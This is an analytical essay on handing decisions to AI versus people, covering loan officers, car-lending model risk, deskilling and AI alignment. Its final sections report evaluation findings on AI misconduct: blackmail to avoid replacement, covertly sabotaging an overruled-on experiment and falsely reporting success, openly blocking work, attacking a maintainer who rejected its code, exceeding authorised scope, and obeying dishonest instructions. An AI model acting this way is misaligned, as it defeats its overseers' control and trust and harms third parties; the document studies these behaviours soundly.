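At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has given a recommendation and an officer has made the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for bringing people back. A new cap on interest rates limited how much more the AI could charge to make up for high risk. Tougher competition also pushed the lender towards a wider range of customers, for whom soft information probably matters more.

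The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender then assigns the application to an officer at random. He holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application, makes the decision and writes down his reasons.

Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them. On average, the officers approved a credit line of about 162,000 yuan where the AI had suggested 127,000, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and allowed about 25 months instead of 17.

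Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions raised profit by an average of 0.209% of the amount lent. The effect varied widely around this small average, with a standard deviation of 6.164 percentage points, and the officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

### How the AI's profit was worked out

Only the officers' decisions took effect, so Chen and colleagues had to calculate what the AI would have earned. They assumed that the amount a customer borrows rises in proportion to the credit line, and that the customer would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. When the AI had recommended rejecting a customer, they assumed the lender would have lent the AI's suggested amount to other customers at the previous month's average rate.

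An example from their appendix shows how a larger credit line can raise the profit in this calculation. The AI recommended a line of up to 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, but the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The customer borrowed 100,000, and the lender made a profit of 5,933. Because the AI's line was half as large, the calculation assumes that the customer would have borrowed only 50,000 on the AI's terms, for a profit of 3,491. By this calculation, the officer added 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

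The AI's terms would have earned about 7.0% on each yuan lent, though, while the officer's earned 5.9%. The officer made a larger profit only because he lent twice as much. On average, too, the officers' credit lines were 27% larger than the AI's, but their profits were only 9% larger. If the lender could have lent the extra money to somebody else on good terms, the officers' contribution might disappear.

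The assumption about defaults could be wrong in either direction, because a smaller loan might have been easier to repay but a higher interest rate might have made repayment harder. The data also leave out rejected applications, because Chinese privacy law does not let the lender keep them. Chen and colleagues think this matters little, since the lender told them officers rarely reject a loan the AI has approved.

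### Knowledge and self-interest in the same officers

The study mainly compares loans, and these problems affect those comparisons less than they affect the average. The table shows how the officers' contribution differed by circumstance, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote long comments | 25% | +0.37 |
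| Comments discuss the prospects of the business | 14% | +0.22 |
| Comments mention support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| The employee who prepared the application works in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
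| Officer was behind on approvals that day | 41% | −0.70 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 |
| Officer approved the loan just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.38 |

Chen and colleagues treat the comments and referrals as signs of soft information. For example, one officer noted that a borrower's son strongly supported the family business and might help with repayment. Each sign was associated with a contribution from the officer that was larger by 3.5% to 7.5% of a standard deviation.

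Officers contributed less when they had conflicts of interest, by 9.7% to 16.2% of a standard deviation. An officer from the borrower's home province might know more about him but might also want to do him a favour, and the favouritism seems to have outweighed the knowledge. Officers are supposed to visit and monitor the employees who prepare applications, and a remote location makes this harder. The lender also put pressure on officers by displaying their approvals on a large screen in the meeting room, and those who had fallen behind made worse decisions.

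Multiplying each difference by how often it occurs gives a rough comparison of these effects. The five signs of soft information add about 0.32 points to the average loan, and the three conflicts of interest subtract about 0.41. This calculation counts some loans more than once and treats correlations as causes, but it suggests that officers' knowledge and self-interest were of similar importance at this lender.

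The evidence of harm from conflicts of interest is also more robust than the evidence on soft information. When Chen and colleagues assumed that customers would borrow the same amount whatever their credit line, up to the AI's limit, all three conflicts still had a statistically significant effect, but only two of the five signs of soft information did.

The largest difference in the table is the hardest to interpret. Chen and colleagues argue that an AI is especially good at assessing borrowers who have several loans, so officers who depart from its advice in these cases probably distrust algorithms. One officer told them that he and his colleagues had "better judgement than the model". Risk could also explain the difference, because such borrowers are riskier and an officer who lends more than the AI recommended loses more when a loan goes wrong. But the effect remained when Chen and colleagues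 looked only at loans that did not default, which makes this explanation less likely. The officers may also have found complicated cases hard, as the car lender's underwriters seem to have.

### Paying officers for better loans

Until July 2024, the lender did not explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated officers. It then began to give equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on his approvals over the previous 12 months.

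After the change, officers' comments about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains. Coming from the same province as the borrower, or relying on an employee in a remote area, no longer had a statistically significant effect. This is consistent with better incentives leading officers to use their knowledge for the lender rather than themselves.

Other problems got worse. Falling behind colleagues did more damage than before, perhaps because half of the evaluation still depended on the number of approvals. The two signs of distrust in the AI were also associated with larger losses, and the signs of fatigue became statistically significant. An officer who is held responsible for defaults may rely more on his own judgement, which helps only if it is better than the AI's.

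The change was not an experiment. The lender also separated its loan department from the department that finds customers at about the same time, and the officers had six more months of practice with the AI. Even so, the pattern fits the distinction between preferences and mistakes. Aghion and Tirole's bonus works by changing what the agent wants, so there is no reason to expect it to improve the judgement of somebody who already wants the right thing.

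### Why overrides helped in some places and not in others

Whether people improve on the machine's decisions depends partly on whether they can learn something it could not. Suppliers helped most with customers who left few public traces, and the Chinese officers did best when they had learned about a borrower's family or business. The bail judges mostly had a written report to go on. But access to people is not enough. The recruiters could also interview applicants, and those who relied most on their own judgement did worse.

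Feedback may also matter. A supplier soon sees whether a customer has paid, while a recruiter who does not supervise her hires may never connect an early departure with her decision. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need a chance to learn from experience to develop sound intuition, but none of these studies varied how much feedback people got.

The theory of delegation usually assumes an employee who knows something useful but has different aims from the organisation. This describes the Chinese officers fairly well, but not most of the bail judges, whose additional information made their decisions worse even though the law gave them a clear aim. When a person's private impressions add nothing, there is no trade-off between knowledge and bias, and the organisation loses nothing by taking the decision away from them.

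The average result also depends on who is in the sample. A court with only the best tenth of the judges would have produced the opposite result, and the Chinese lender's small average gain combines loans that officers improved with almost as many that they made worse.

None of these studies measured whether people investigate less once they lose authority. If they do, the recruiters' current results overstate how useful their reports would be if a machine made the decision.

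Most of the machines were also narrow predictors. The bail algorithm adds up points, Credit2B's network classifies payments as late or on time, and the Chinese lender's AI uses methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision rules into one forecast. None of them could ask an applicant why his debts had risen. An agent built on a language model could ask, and might gather some of the soft information that gave people their advantage, though applicants might also learn what to tell it. Chen and colleagues used a language model, BERT, to sort the officers' comments by topic for their research, but the officers still had to ask the questions and decide which answers to believe.

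## Changed conditions and the loss of human expertise

An organisation that gives a decision to an AI usually does so for years. In that time, conditions may change in ways the AI's training data do not cover, and the people who used to decide may lose the skill they would need to take over. The organisation may therefore have a reason to leave decisions with people even if the AI does better in normal years. The strength of this reason depends on how skilled those people are, so it helps to know when experience produces skill.

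### When experience produces sound judgement

In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Kahneman and Klein explain skilled intuition as recognition. They cite research on nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew, but they had seen enough sick babies to recognise the signs. Such skill requires a predictable environment, good feedback and plenty of practice. Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has it, because people without the skill can feel just as sure.

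People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. A manager who gives the best assignments to the recruits he rated highly may confirm his own judgement in much the same way.

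A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, found expertise among test pilots, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and people who select staff. Auditors appeared on both lists, since they may judge accounts receivable well but are much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

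Organisations therefore can't assume that a senior employee's judgement is good across the whole job. Routine decisions with quick results, such as choosing a delivery route or granting a month's trade credit, come closest to meeting the conditions for good judgement. Hiring usually doesn't provide adequate feedback. Mergers don't either, and they also provide too little practice, because a manager is unlikely to see many of them in a career, as Collins points out in *Expertise*.

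Kahneman and Klein name approving personal loans as a job where algorithms should replace people. Few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak, so an algorithm gains from weighing the same signs consistently. But they add that an algorithm needs a body of similar past cases, and that changing conditions must be unlikely to make it obsolete.

Human intuition can also fail when conditions change. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has unexpected damage, facing a fire unlike any they have experienced. Real experts can often notice that a situation is abnormal and stop relying on habit. A loan underwriter might be no better than an algorithm at predicting ordinary defaults but still realise sooner that the usual signs no longer predict them.

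### Car loans after the pandemic began

Model risk is the risk that an AI trained on past data makes mistakes when conditions change. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) looked for this risk in US car lending before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some lenders, such as Ford Credit and Capital One, automate nearly all their approvals, while others, such as the finance arms of Nissan and Toyota, also use human underwriters. Her data cover about 4.5 million new-car loans made from 2018 to 2022 and show whether a person or a system approved each one.

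Lenders tend to send riskier applications to people, so comparing all automated loans with all manual ones would be unfair to the underwriters. Khoei instead studied Nissan and Volkswagen loans near the credit scores at which the chance of automated approval jumped (720 at Nissan, 660 and 700 at Volkswagen). At Nissan, borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 are much alike, but the one with 721 is more likely to get an automated decision. Among the roughly 180,000 loans to borrowers within 20 points of these cut-offs, automated and manual loans had similar default rates before the pandemic.

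She also compared lenders that automate everything with lenders that use both methods. The table shows how many percentage points the default rate on automated lending rose, relative to the alternative, once the pandemic began.

| Comparison | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Within 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated and manual loans near the cut-offs | 3.6 | 9.1 | 14.3 |
| Fully automated and mixed lenders | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

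The deterioration at fully automated lenders was worst among risky borrowers. For 12-month defaults, it was 2.6 points larger for people with below-median credit scores than for everyone else, and 0.8 points larger for people with below-median incomes.

Khoei found no meaningful change in who was borrowing, but near the cut-offs, automated loans became larger than manual ones, both in dollars and relative to the car's value. She infers that underwriters had become more careful. They could see that government support and payment holidays had temporarily inflated credit scores, and they could expect layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest. The automated systems could not adjust for this until new repayment data arrived. The gap in defaults narrowed in the third year, which she attributes to lenders updating their models.

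### Other explanations for the gap

Larger loans are harder to repay, and automated loans also came to have higher interest rates than manual ones. Some of the extra defaults may therefore be due to the loans' terms, even if the systems ranked borrowers as accurately as before. Khoei reasonably treats the terms as part of the systems' failure to adapt, but a lender could fix bad terms without having an underwriter read each application.

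The estimated effects near the cut-offs also need cautious interpretation. Over the whole period, only 1.4% of those loans defaulted within 24 months, so the default rate on automated loans cannot have risen by 9.1 percentage points on average. That estimate applies only to borrowers for whom the cut-off changed whether the decision was automated. Crossing a cut-off made an automated decision only about 8.5 points more likely, so the method scales up a shift of roughly half a point in 24-month defaults to 9.1 points. It also scales up chance variation, and the 36-month estimate is compatible with anything from about 2.5 to 26 points.

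A more serious problem is that defaults fell after the pandemic began. Khoei's summary figures imply that the 12-month default rate across all lenders dropped from about 1.9% to about 0.5%. Before the pandemic, the rate was 0.4% at fully automated lenders and 2.5% at mixed ones, so the rate at mixed lenders had much further to fall. A general drop in defaults would make the automated lenders look worse by comparison even if their systems worked as well as before. It would also affect risky borrowers most, because their default rate had the most room to fall.

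Khoei compares borrowers with similar incomes and credit scores, which should remove part of this problem. It remains in the comparison near the cut-offs, because borrowers just below a cut-off defaulted more often to begin with, and her equation assumes that the link between credit score and default stayed the same throughout. The study makes model risk in lending plausible but does not reliably measure its size.

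Khoei also found that lenders moved few loans to manual review after the shock. She points out that existing underwriters were already at capacity and that new ones take a long time to train. A firm that wants human judgement in a crisis needs to have enough trained staff beforehand.

### How people lose skill when they stop deciding

Taking a decision away from someone removes the practice that builds skill and much of the feedback on their judgment. A manager who no longer chooses whom to hire doesn't find out whether his choice would have worked, and his junior colleagues may never learn to choose. This loss builds up over years, unlike the reduced effort within a single case. If the firm sends him only the cases that puzzle the AI, he may also lose his sense of what a normal case looks like, which he needs to notice an abnormal one.

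The best-known evidence of skill loss among experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

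The share of those examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed between them. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer prevention. The Decoder, a news site, notes that the study covered a single AI system.

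Three months is a short time to lose skill built over decades. The doctors may have kept their ability to recognise adenomas but searched for them less carefully after getting used to an AI that pointed them out. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would do the same harm to a patient examined without the AI.

The AI could still have improved detection overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI assistance raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If that gain and the decline in unassisted examinations both applied at one clinic, the AI would have to be used in more than about 43% of examinations to raise detection overall. An AI that people use nearly all the time can therefore be worthwhile and still leave them less prepared for when it fails.

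### Learning a new skill with an AI's help

In a randomised experiment for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would need to supervise an AI that writes code. The AI group was not significantly faster.

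Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in three of them, which included asking for explanations or asking only conceptual questions. Scores ranged from 24% to 39% in the other three, where people let the AI do more of the thinking. However, participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may simply have asked better questions.

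Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when an AI does it, but objects to drawing broader conclusions from the study. About half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the AI's code, and without them the AI group was 25% faster. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, an old model by the time the study appeared. And a programmer who learns less from each task may still learn more in a year by completing more tasks. On the quiz averages, the AI users learned about three quarters as much, so they would need to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. This calculation assumes that knowing a little about many libraries is as useful as knowing a few thoroughly, which may not be true when something breaks.

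Results from other experiments are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the later unaided test scores of 211 participants by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, unaided performance fell overall by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

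Using an AI therefore does not always make people less skilled, and an adviser that explains its reasoning might even train them. But these studies covered only hours, weeks or a few months, and the participants kept control of their work. People who lose authority over a decision entirely would get less practice than the Polish doctors, who still performed every examination themselves. The studies did not measure how much faster these people's skill would fade or how quickly it would return.

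### Keeping authority as insurance

Leaving decisions with people to preserve their skill works like an insurance policy. Each year the firm gives up profit c because people do worse than the AI in normal conditions. Each year there is also a probability s of a shock, in which practised staff avert a loss L that the AI would have caused. Keeping human authority raises expected profit when sL is greater than c.

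Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is $1 million, s is 5% and L is $30 million. The insurance is worth $1.5 million a year, which is more than c, so the lender should leave the decision with its underwriters. If a shock came only once in 40 years on average, the insurance would be worth $0.75 million a year, which is less than c, and the AI should decide.

This rule assumes that staff can do nothing useful in a shock once they have stopped making the decision. That is true if the firm dismisses them, although c should then include their salaries. If they stay and their skill fades gradually, the AI can decide in normal years and they can still step in during a shock. If they could still avert a share k of L, keeping them in practice is worth only s(1 − k)L in a given year. With k at 80%, that is $0.3 million in the example, well below the $1 million it costs.

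The trouble comes later, as underwriters lose their skill. Suppose they have all of it in the first year after the AI takes over, then lose a fifth of what remains each year.

| Year under AI authority | Skill left | Expected loss that year from missing skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $0 |
| 3 | 64% | $0.54 million |
| 6 | 33% | $1.01 million |
| 10 | 13% | $1.30 million |

In each of the first five years, the lender saves more than it expects to lose, but from the sixth year its expected annual losses exceed its savings. Over ten years it still gains overall, saving $10 million against expected losses of $8.3 million. Over 15 years, total expected losses slightly exceed total savings. If underwriters lost half of their remaining skill each year, this would happen within six years. A manager whose results are judged over three or four years would give the AI authority at either rate of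 skill loss, and his successor could not restore the lost skill just by returning the decision to the underwriters.

### Drills, retraining and simpler rules

Drills may preserve skill more cheaply than leaving people every decision. Suppose the underwriters in the example decide a randomly chosen tenth of applications, at a cost of $0.1 million a year in lost profit. If this kept 80% of their skill, the expected loss from the missing 20% would be $0.3 million a year, for a total of $0.4 million. Leaving them every decision would cost $1 million, and giving them no practice would lead to an expected loss approaching $1.5 million a year. The Decoder cites experts who also recommend that doctors regularly practise without AI. Goedecke suggests that programmers might need to spend 20% of their time studying their code.

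No one knows how much practice is enough to maintain skill. In the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the AI after it arrived, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. Practising on a tenth of applications may therefore be far too little. Practice also teaches little without feedback, and a car loan can take years to default, so underwriters might learn faster from old applications whose outcomes the lender already knows. A lender that employed only enough underwriters for a tenth of its applications would also face the shortage Khoei describes if it suddenly needed them for the rest.

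Retraining the AI faster reduces L. If the $30 million loss builds up evenly over two years and the lender can correct its model after one, L falls to $15 million and the insurance is worth only $0.75 million a year. How fast a lender can retrain depends partly on how soon it learns whether borrowers will repay.

A lender can also act before it has that data. A senior manager who realises that credit scores have become inflated can lower the maximum loan for every automated approval. Khoei says major changes to lending rules typically needed a regulator's approval, which could take a long time. Lenders can also pause lending, which avoids bad loans but means losing good ones too. She cites research by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz on online small-business lenders that reduced or halted lending in March 2020, when their models became unreliable.

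Blanket rules like these take account of changed conditions, but they treat a waiter and a nurse with the same credit score alike. Having people judge individual cases is worthwhile when a shock affects similar-looking cases differently and the data do not yet show how each is affected.

The cost of using people also depends on the kind of case. For the fairly safe borrowers near Khoei's cut-offs, loans handled by people and by machines defaulted at similar rates in normal times, so using people cost a lender little beyond the underwriters' salaries. *Rise of the Machines* found that the machine's usual advantage is larger among riskier borrowers, so c is higher for them. If Khoei is right, L is also higher for these borrowers, so the lender most needs the insurance of human underwriting for the same loans on which it costs most.

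## Whether the AI really is better aligned

The case for giving an AI authority depends on the AI serving the principal more faithfully than the employee does. In the 2020 model, this means m, the average value of the AI's answer, is larger than α, the value of the manager's favourite. A firm has to find out what m is, whereas Athey and colleagues could choose a value for it.

Korinek and Balwit see a potential advantage for the AI over an employee. A principal can rarely change what an employee wants, so she pays him to act as if he shared her aims, whereas a developer can try to build the right aims into an AI from the start. For this to work, the principal has to work out what she wants and convey it to the AI, and the AI has to turn it into the right actions. An employee goes through the same steps, but he has more help in understanding what she wants.

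### Filling the gaps in an instruction

A complete contract would specify what to do in every situation that could arise, and nobody can write one for an employee or an AI. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this point to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a contract would have to define the right response and its reward for every possible input, and there are too many inputs to list. Developers therefore have to train their systems on an incomplete statement of what they want.

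People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. The designer never thought to mention a vase that stands in the way, and the robot knocks it over because going round would take longer. A human worker would walk round the vase, knowing without being told that his employer would blame him for breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can connect an incomplete instruction to these wider norms, as people do.

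The same gap exists in hiring. A manager told to hire people who will stay at least a year knows that he must not reject women because they might have children, but an algorithm that predicts length of stay may reject them for that reason unless somebody prevents it.

Language models have probably narrowed this gap since 2019. They learn from so much human writing that a current one would very likely know not to break the vase. But it might not follow that norm when doing so gets in the way of the task. The worker could lose a job and a reputation for breaking the norm, whereas an AI has only its training to make it comply. The AI may also fill a gap with a term that its developer would like and the principal would not.

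### Conflicts of interest move to designers and buyers

Firms sometimes automate a decision to get self-interested people out of it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the decision then reflects the self-interest of the people who design, develop or buy the system. In their example, Amazon used its past hiring decisions to train a system to screen CVs. Those decisions had favoured men, and the system learned to do the same, so a biased choice of training data replaced many separate biased decisions by managers.

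Bias can be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a manager. Amazon found bias against women when it tested a hiring algorithm, and it scrapped the system. A firm can run thousands of invented applications through an algorithm, changing only the applicant's sex, but it can't do that with a manager. If nobody runs the test, however, the same bias affects every applicant.

Designers may have little reason to look for such problems. Every decision system relies on a proxy, a stand-in for what the principal cares about, and a cheap proxy may sell as well as a good one if buyers can't tell them apart. Cofone and Strandburg also expect designers and buyers to concentrate on the errors that attract blame. A released defendant who commits another crime is much more visible than one whom a court detained needlessly. A lender's staff might likewise choose software that rejects good loans to avoid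 defaults, because nobody sees the loans that were never made. The AI would then be as overcautious as a loan officer who fears blame.

Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal because both private employers and public agencies have legal duties to it. But the problem also arises inside a firm, where owners rely on a personnel department to choose a system and on a vendor to build it.

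Cofone and Strandburg suggest examining how a system's errors divide between wrongful acceptances and wrongful refusals, and between groups of people. If the pattern is very lopsided, they would require the designer to justify it or disclose more. Owners could ask a vendor for the same figures, which it could provide without revealing trade secrets. The owners would then have to compare the pattern with how much each kind of error harms them, because some errors are worse for them than others.

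### What a vendor's training rules out

Park argues that firms take on their vendors' values along with their AI. He tested how far a firm's circumstances can change a model's recommendation, using 20 business dilemmas he wrote. Each has a cautious option that fits vendors' published safety aims and another that favours profit, efficiency or competitiveness. In one, contamination at a food producer is within the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the contamination, or stop until it finds the source.

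Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times without further context. He then did the same under each of three kinds of pressure: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. He counted a reversal when a model that favoured the cautious option by default chose the other option more than half the time under pressure.

Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama, from before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and its vendor's values. The other two were small commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Park left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer a substantial share of the dilemmas.

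| | Llama before training | Llama after training | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas where the cautious option was the default | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average choice of that option in those dilemmas, no pressure | 58% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Average choice of that option, under pressure | 43% | 82% | 74% | 98% |
| Reversals under pressure | 20 of 30 | 5 of 57 | 15 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

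The training clearly gave Llama stronger defaults. The evidence that training makes models less responsive is weaker, because a reversal depends on where a model starts. Llama was close to indifferent before the training, so a shift of 15 percentage points was often enough to reverse its choice. The same pressures moved GPT by 26 points but reversed a smaller share of its choices.

Park's theory does take account of the starting point. It assumes that the vendor's training limits how far a model's choices can move from their default. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the model chooses the cautious option with probability p by default, a reversal is possible only when the limit is at least

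½ ln(1/[4p(1 − p)])

This is 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99, so a strong default is much harder to reverse. But a firm can't observe the limit. GPT and Claude both chose the cautious option every time by default, yet pressure reversed 15 of GPT's choices and only one of Claude's. So a firm has to test a system under unusual circumstances to learn how it will respond to them. Park recommends repeating the tests after each update.

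Whether a model reversed also depended on the subject of the decision. Neither commercial model reversed in the dilemmas about honesty or physical safety. In the dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT reversed in seven of nine cases and Claude in one. A firm's choice of vendor therefore partly determines which trade-offs it can still adjust.

In a second study, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Before training, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The priorities remained about as unequal as before. Park deliberately gave no guidance on whom to favour, so the study can't show whether the trained model would have put shareholders first if the firm had asked it to.

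Whether a rigid recommendation is a fault depends on what the principal wants. Owners who dread a food scandal might welcome an AI that recommends stopping production even in a financial crisis. Park is more concerned about cases such as an organisation legally required to allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria. Its AI might be unable to endorse those criteria because the vendor had trained it to avoid discrimination. He also suggests that managers may hand contested decisions to an AI because its fixed defaults settle the argument, and may then become worse at settling such arguments themselves.

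### Staged tests of autonomous AI

The models in Park's study only recommended an option. Other AI systems can also read files, send messages and run programs with little supervision. Developers call these systems "AI agents", although in economics the agent is the employee whose work these systems might take over.

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in simulated jobs at fictional companies, where they had a reason to misbehave. In the best-known scenario, an AI with access to company email learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, but no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has done so in this evaluation.

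How much these perfect scores mean depends on how Anthropic achieved them. Training an experimental model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to 3%. Anthropic then got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This result is more reassuring because these examples did not resemble the tests, so the model could not have learned the answers from them.

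Good results on a familiar test can also mislead. After training on artificial temptations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in testing, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new kinds of failure in more recent models. In one scenario, set in a fictional research project, the AI had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project leader had decided to go ahead anyway. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 runs, and in one of them it reported the experiment as a success. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly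 in one run. The other ten models did nothing covert in 200 runs.

Open disobedience was more common. In 88 of the 240 runs, a model blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team. This is a smaller problem for the principal. An employee who stops a project and says so has exceeded his authority, but his boss can reverse the decision. If he stops it secretly and reports success, she still has the authority to reverse the decision but doesn't know there is anything to reverse.

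These rates do not measure how often such behaviour happens in practice, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and refined this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other models might do worse in scenarios designed around them. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, though the model interfered secretly in four of the other eight. Even a model that behaves well in all 20 runs could misbehave up to about 16% of the time, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

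### Evidence from ordinary work

Anthropic has also tried Claude in the more ordinary job of running a small shop in its office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money at first, because Claude sold some goods for less than they cost and staff talked it into discounts and free items. Claude was too eager to please customers at the owner's expense, but it had no evident aim of its own. Later versions did better with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and Lynch and colleagues now describe the shop as profitable. A profit is evidence that the AI serves its owner tolerably well, though it does not show that a human shopkeeper would have done worse.

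Lynch and colleagues also describe misconduct outside a test. An autonomous AI proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, and one of its maintainers rejected the change. The AI then published an article attacking him to make him reverse his decision. This shows that such behaviour can happen in real use, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults it had found in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The press reports give no rates for either problem.

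The same model had become better at completing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep such a system within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. In the 2020 model, the firm faces no such trade-off because it can raise the AI's reliability, E, without changing its alignment, m. If training an AI not to give up also makes it exceed its authority, a higher E may come with a lower m. A firm might then prefer a less persistent AI that asks for help when it gets stuck.

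Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate incident on 20 September, in which another OpenAI model contacted a public chatbot during training although it should have stayed offline. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. An AI with authority over payments could do a lot of damage in that time, so an organisation that relies on monitoring also needs somebody who can act on an alert quickly.

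### Obedience at other people's expense

An AI that does exactly what its operator asks can still harm others. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which people could earn more by cheating, such as reporting die rolls for money. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting it a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, they could get it to cheat without telling it to lie, and only 12% to 16% were honest.

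In other experiments, participants wrote instructions for either a person or a language model. They did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Rules against cheating in the specific task made the models follow such instructions less often, but usually did not stop them entirely. The stakes were small, and newer models may behave differently. Still, employees who refuse to cheat protect other people, and replacing those employees with an obedient AI removes that protection.

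Park asked commercial models for advice, and they never abandoned the honest option under pressure. Köbis and colleagues gave models instructions to carry out. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, since a model may recommend honesty and still obey a dishonest order.

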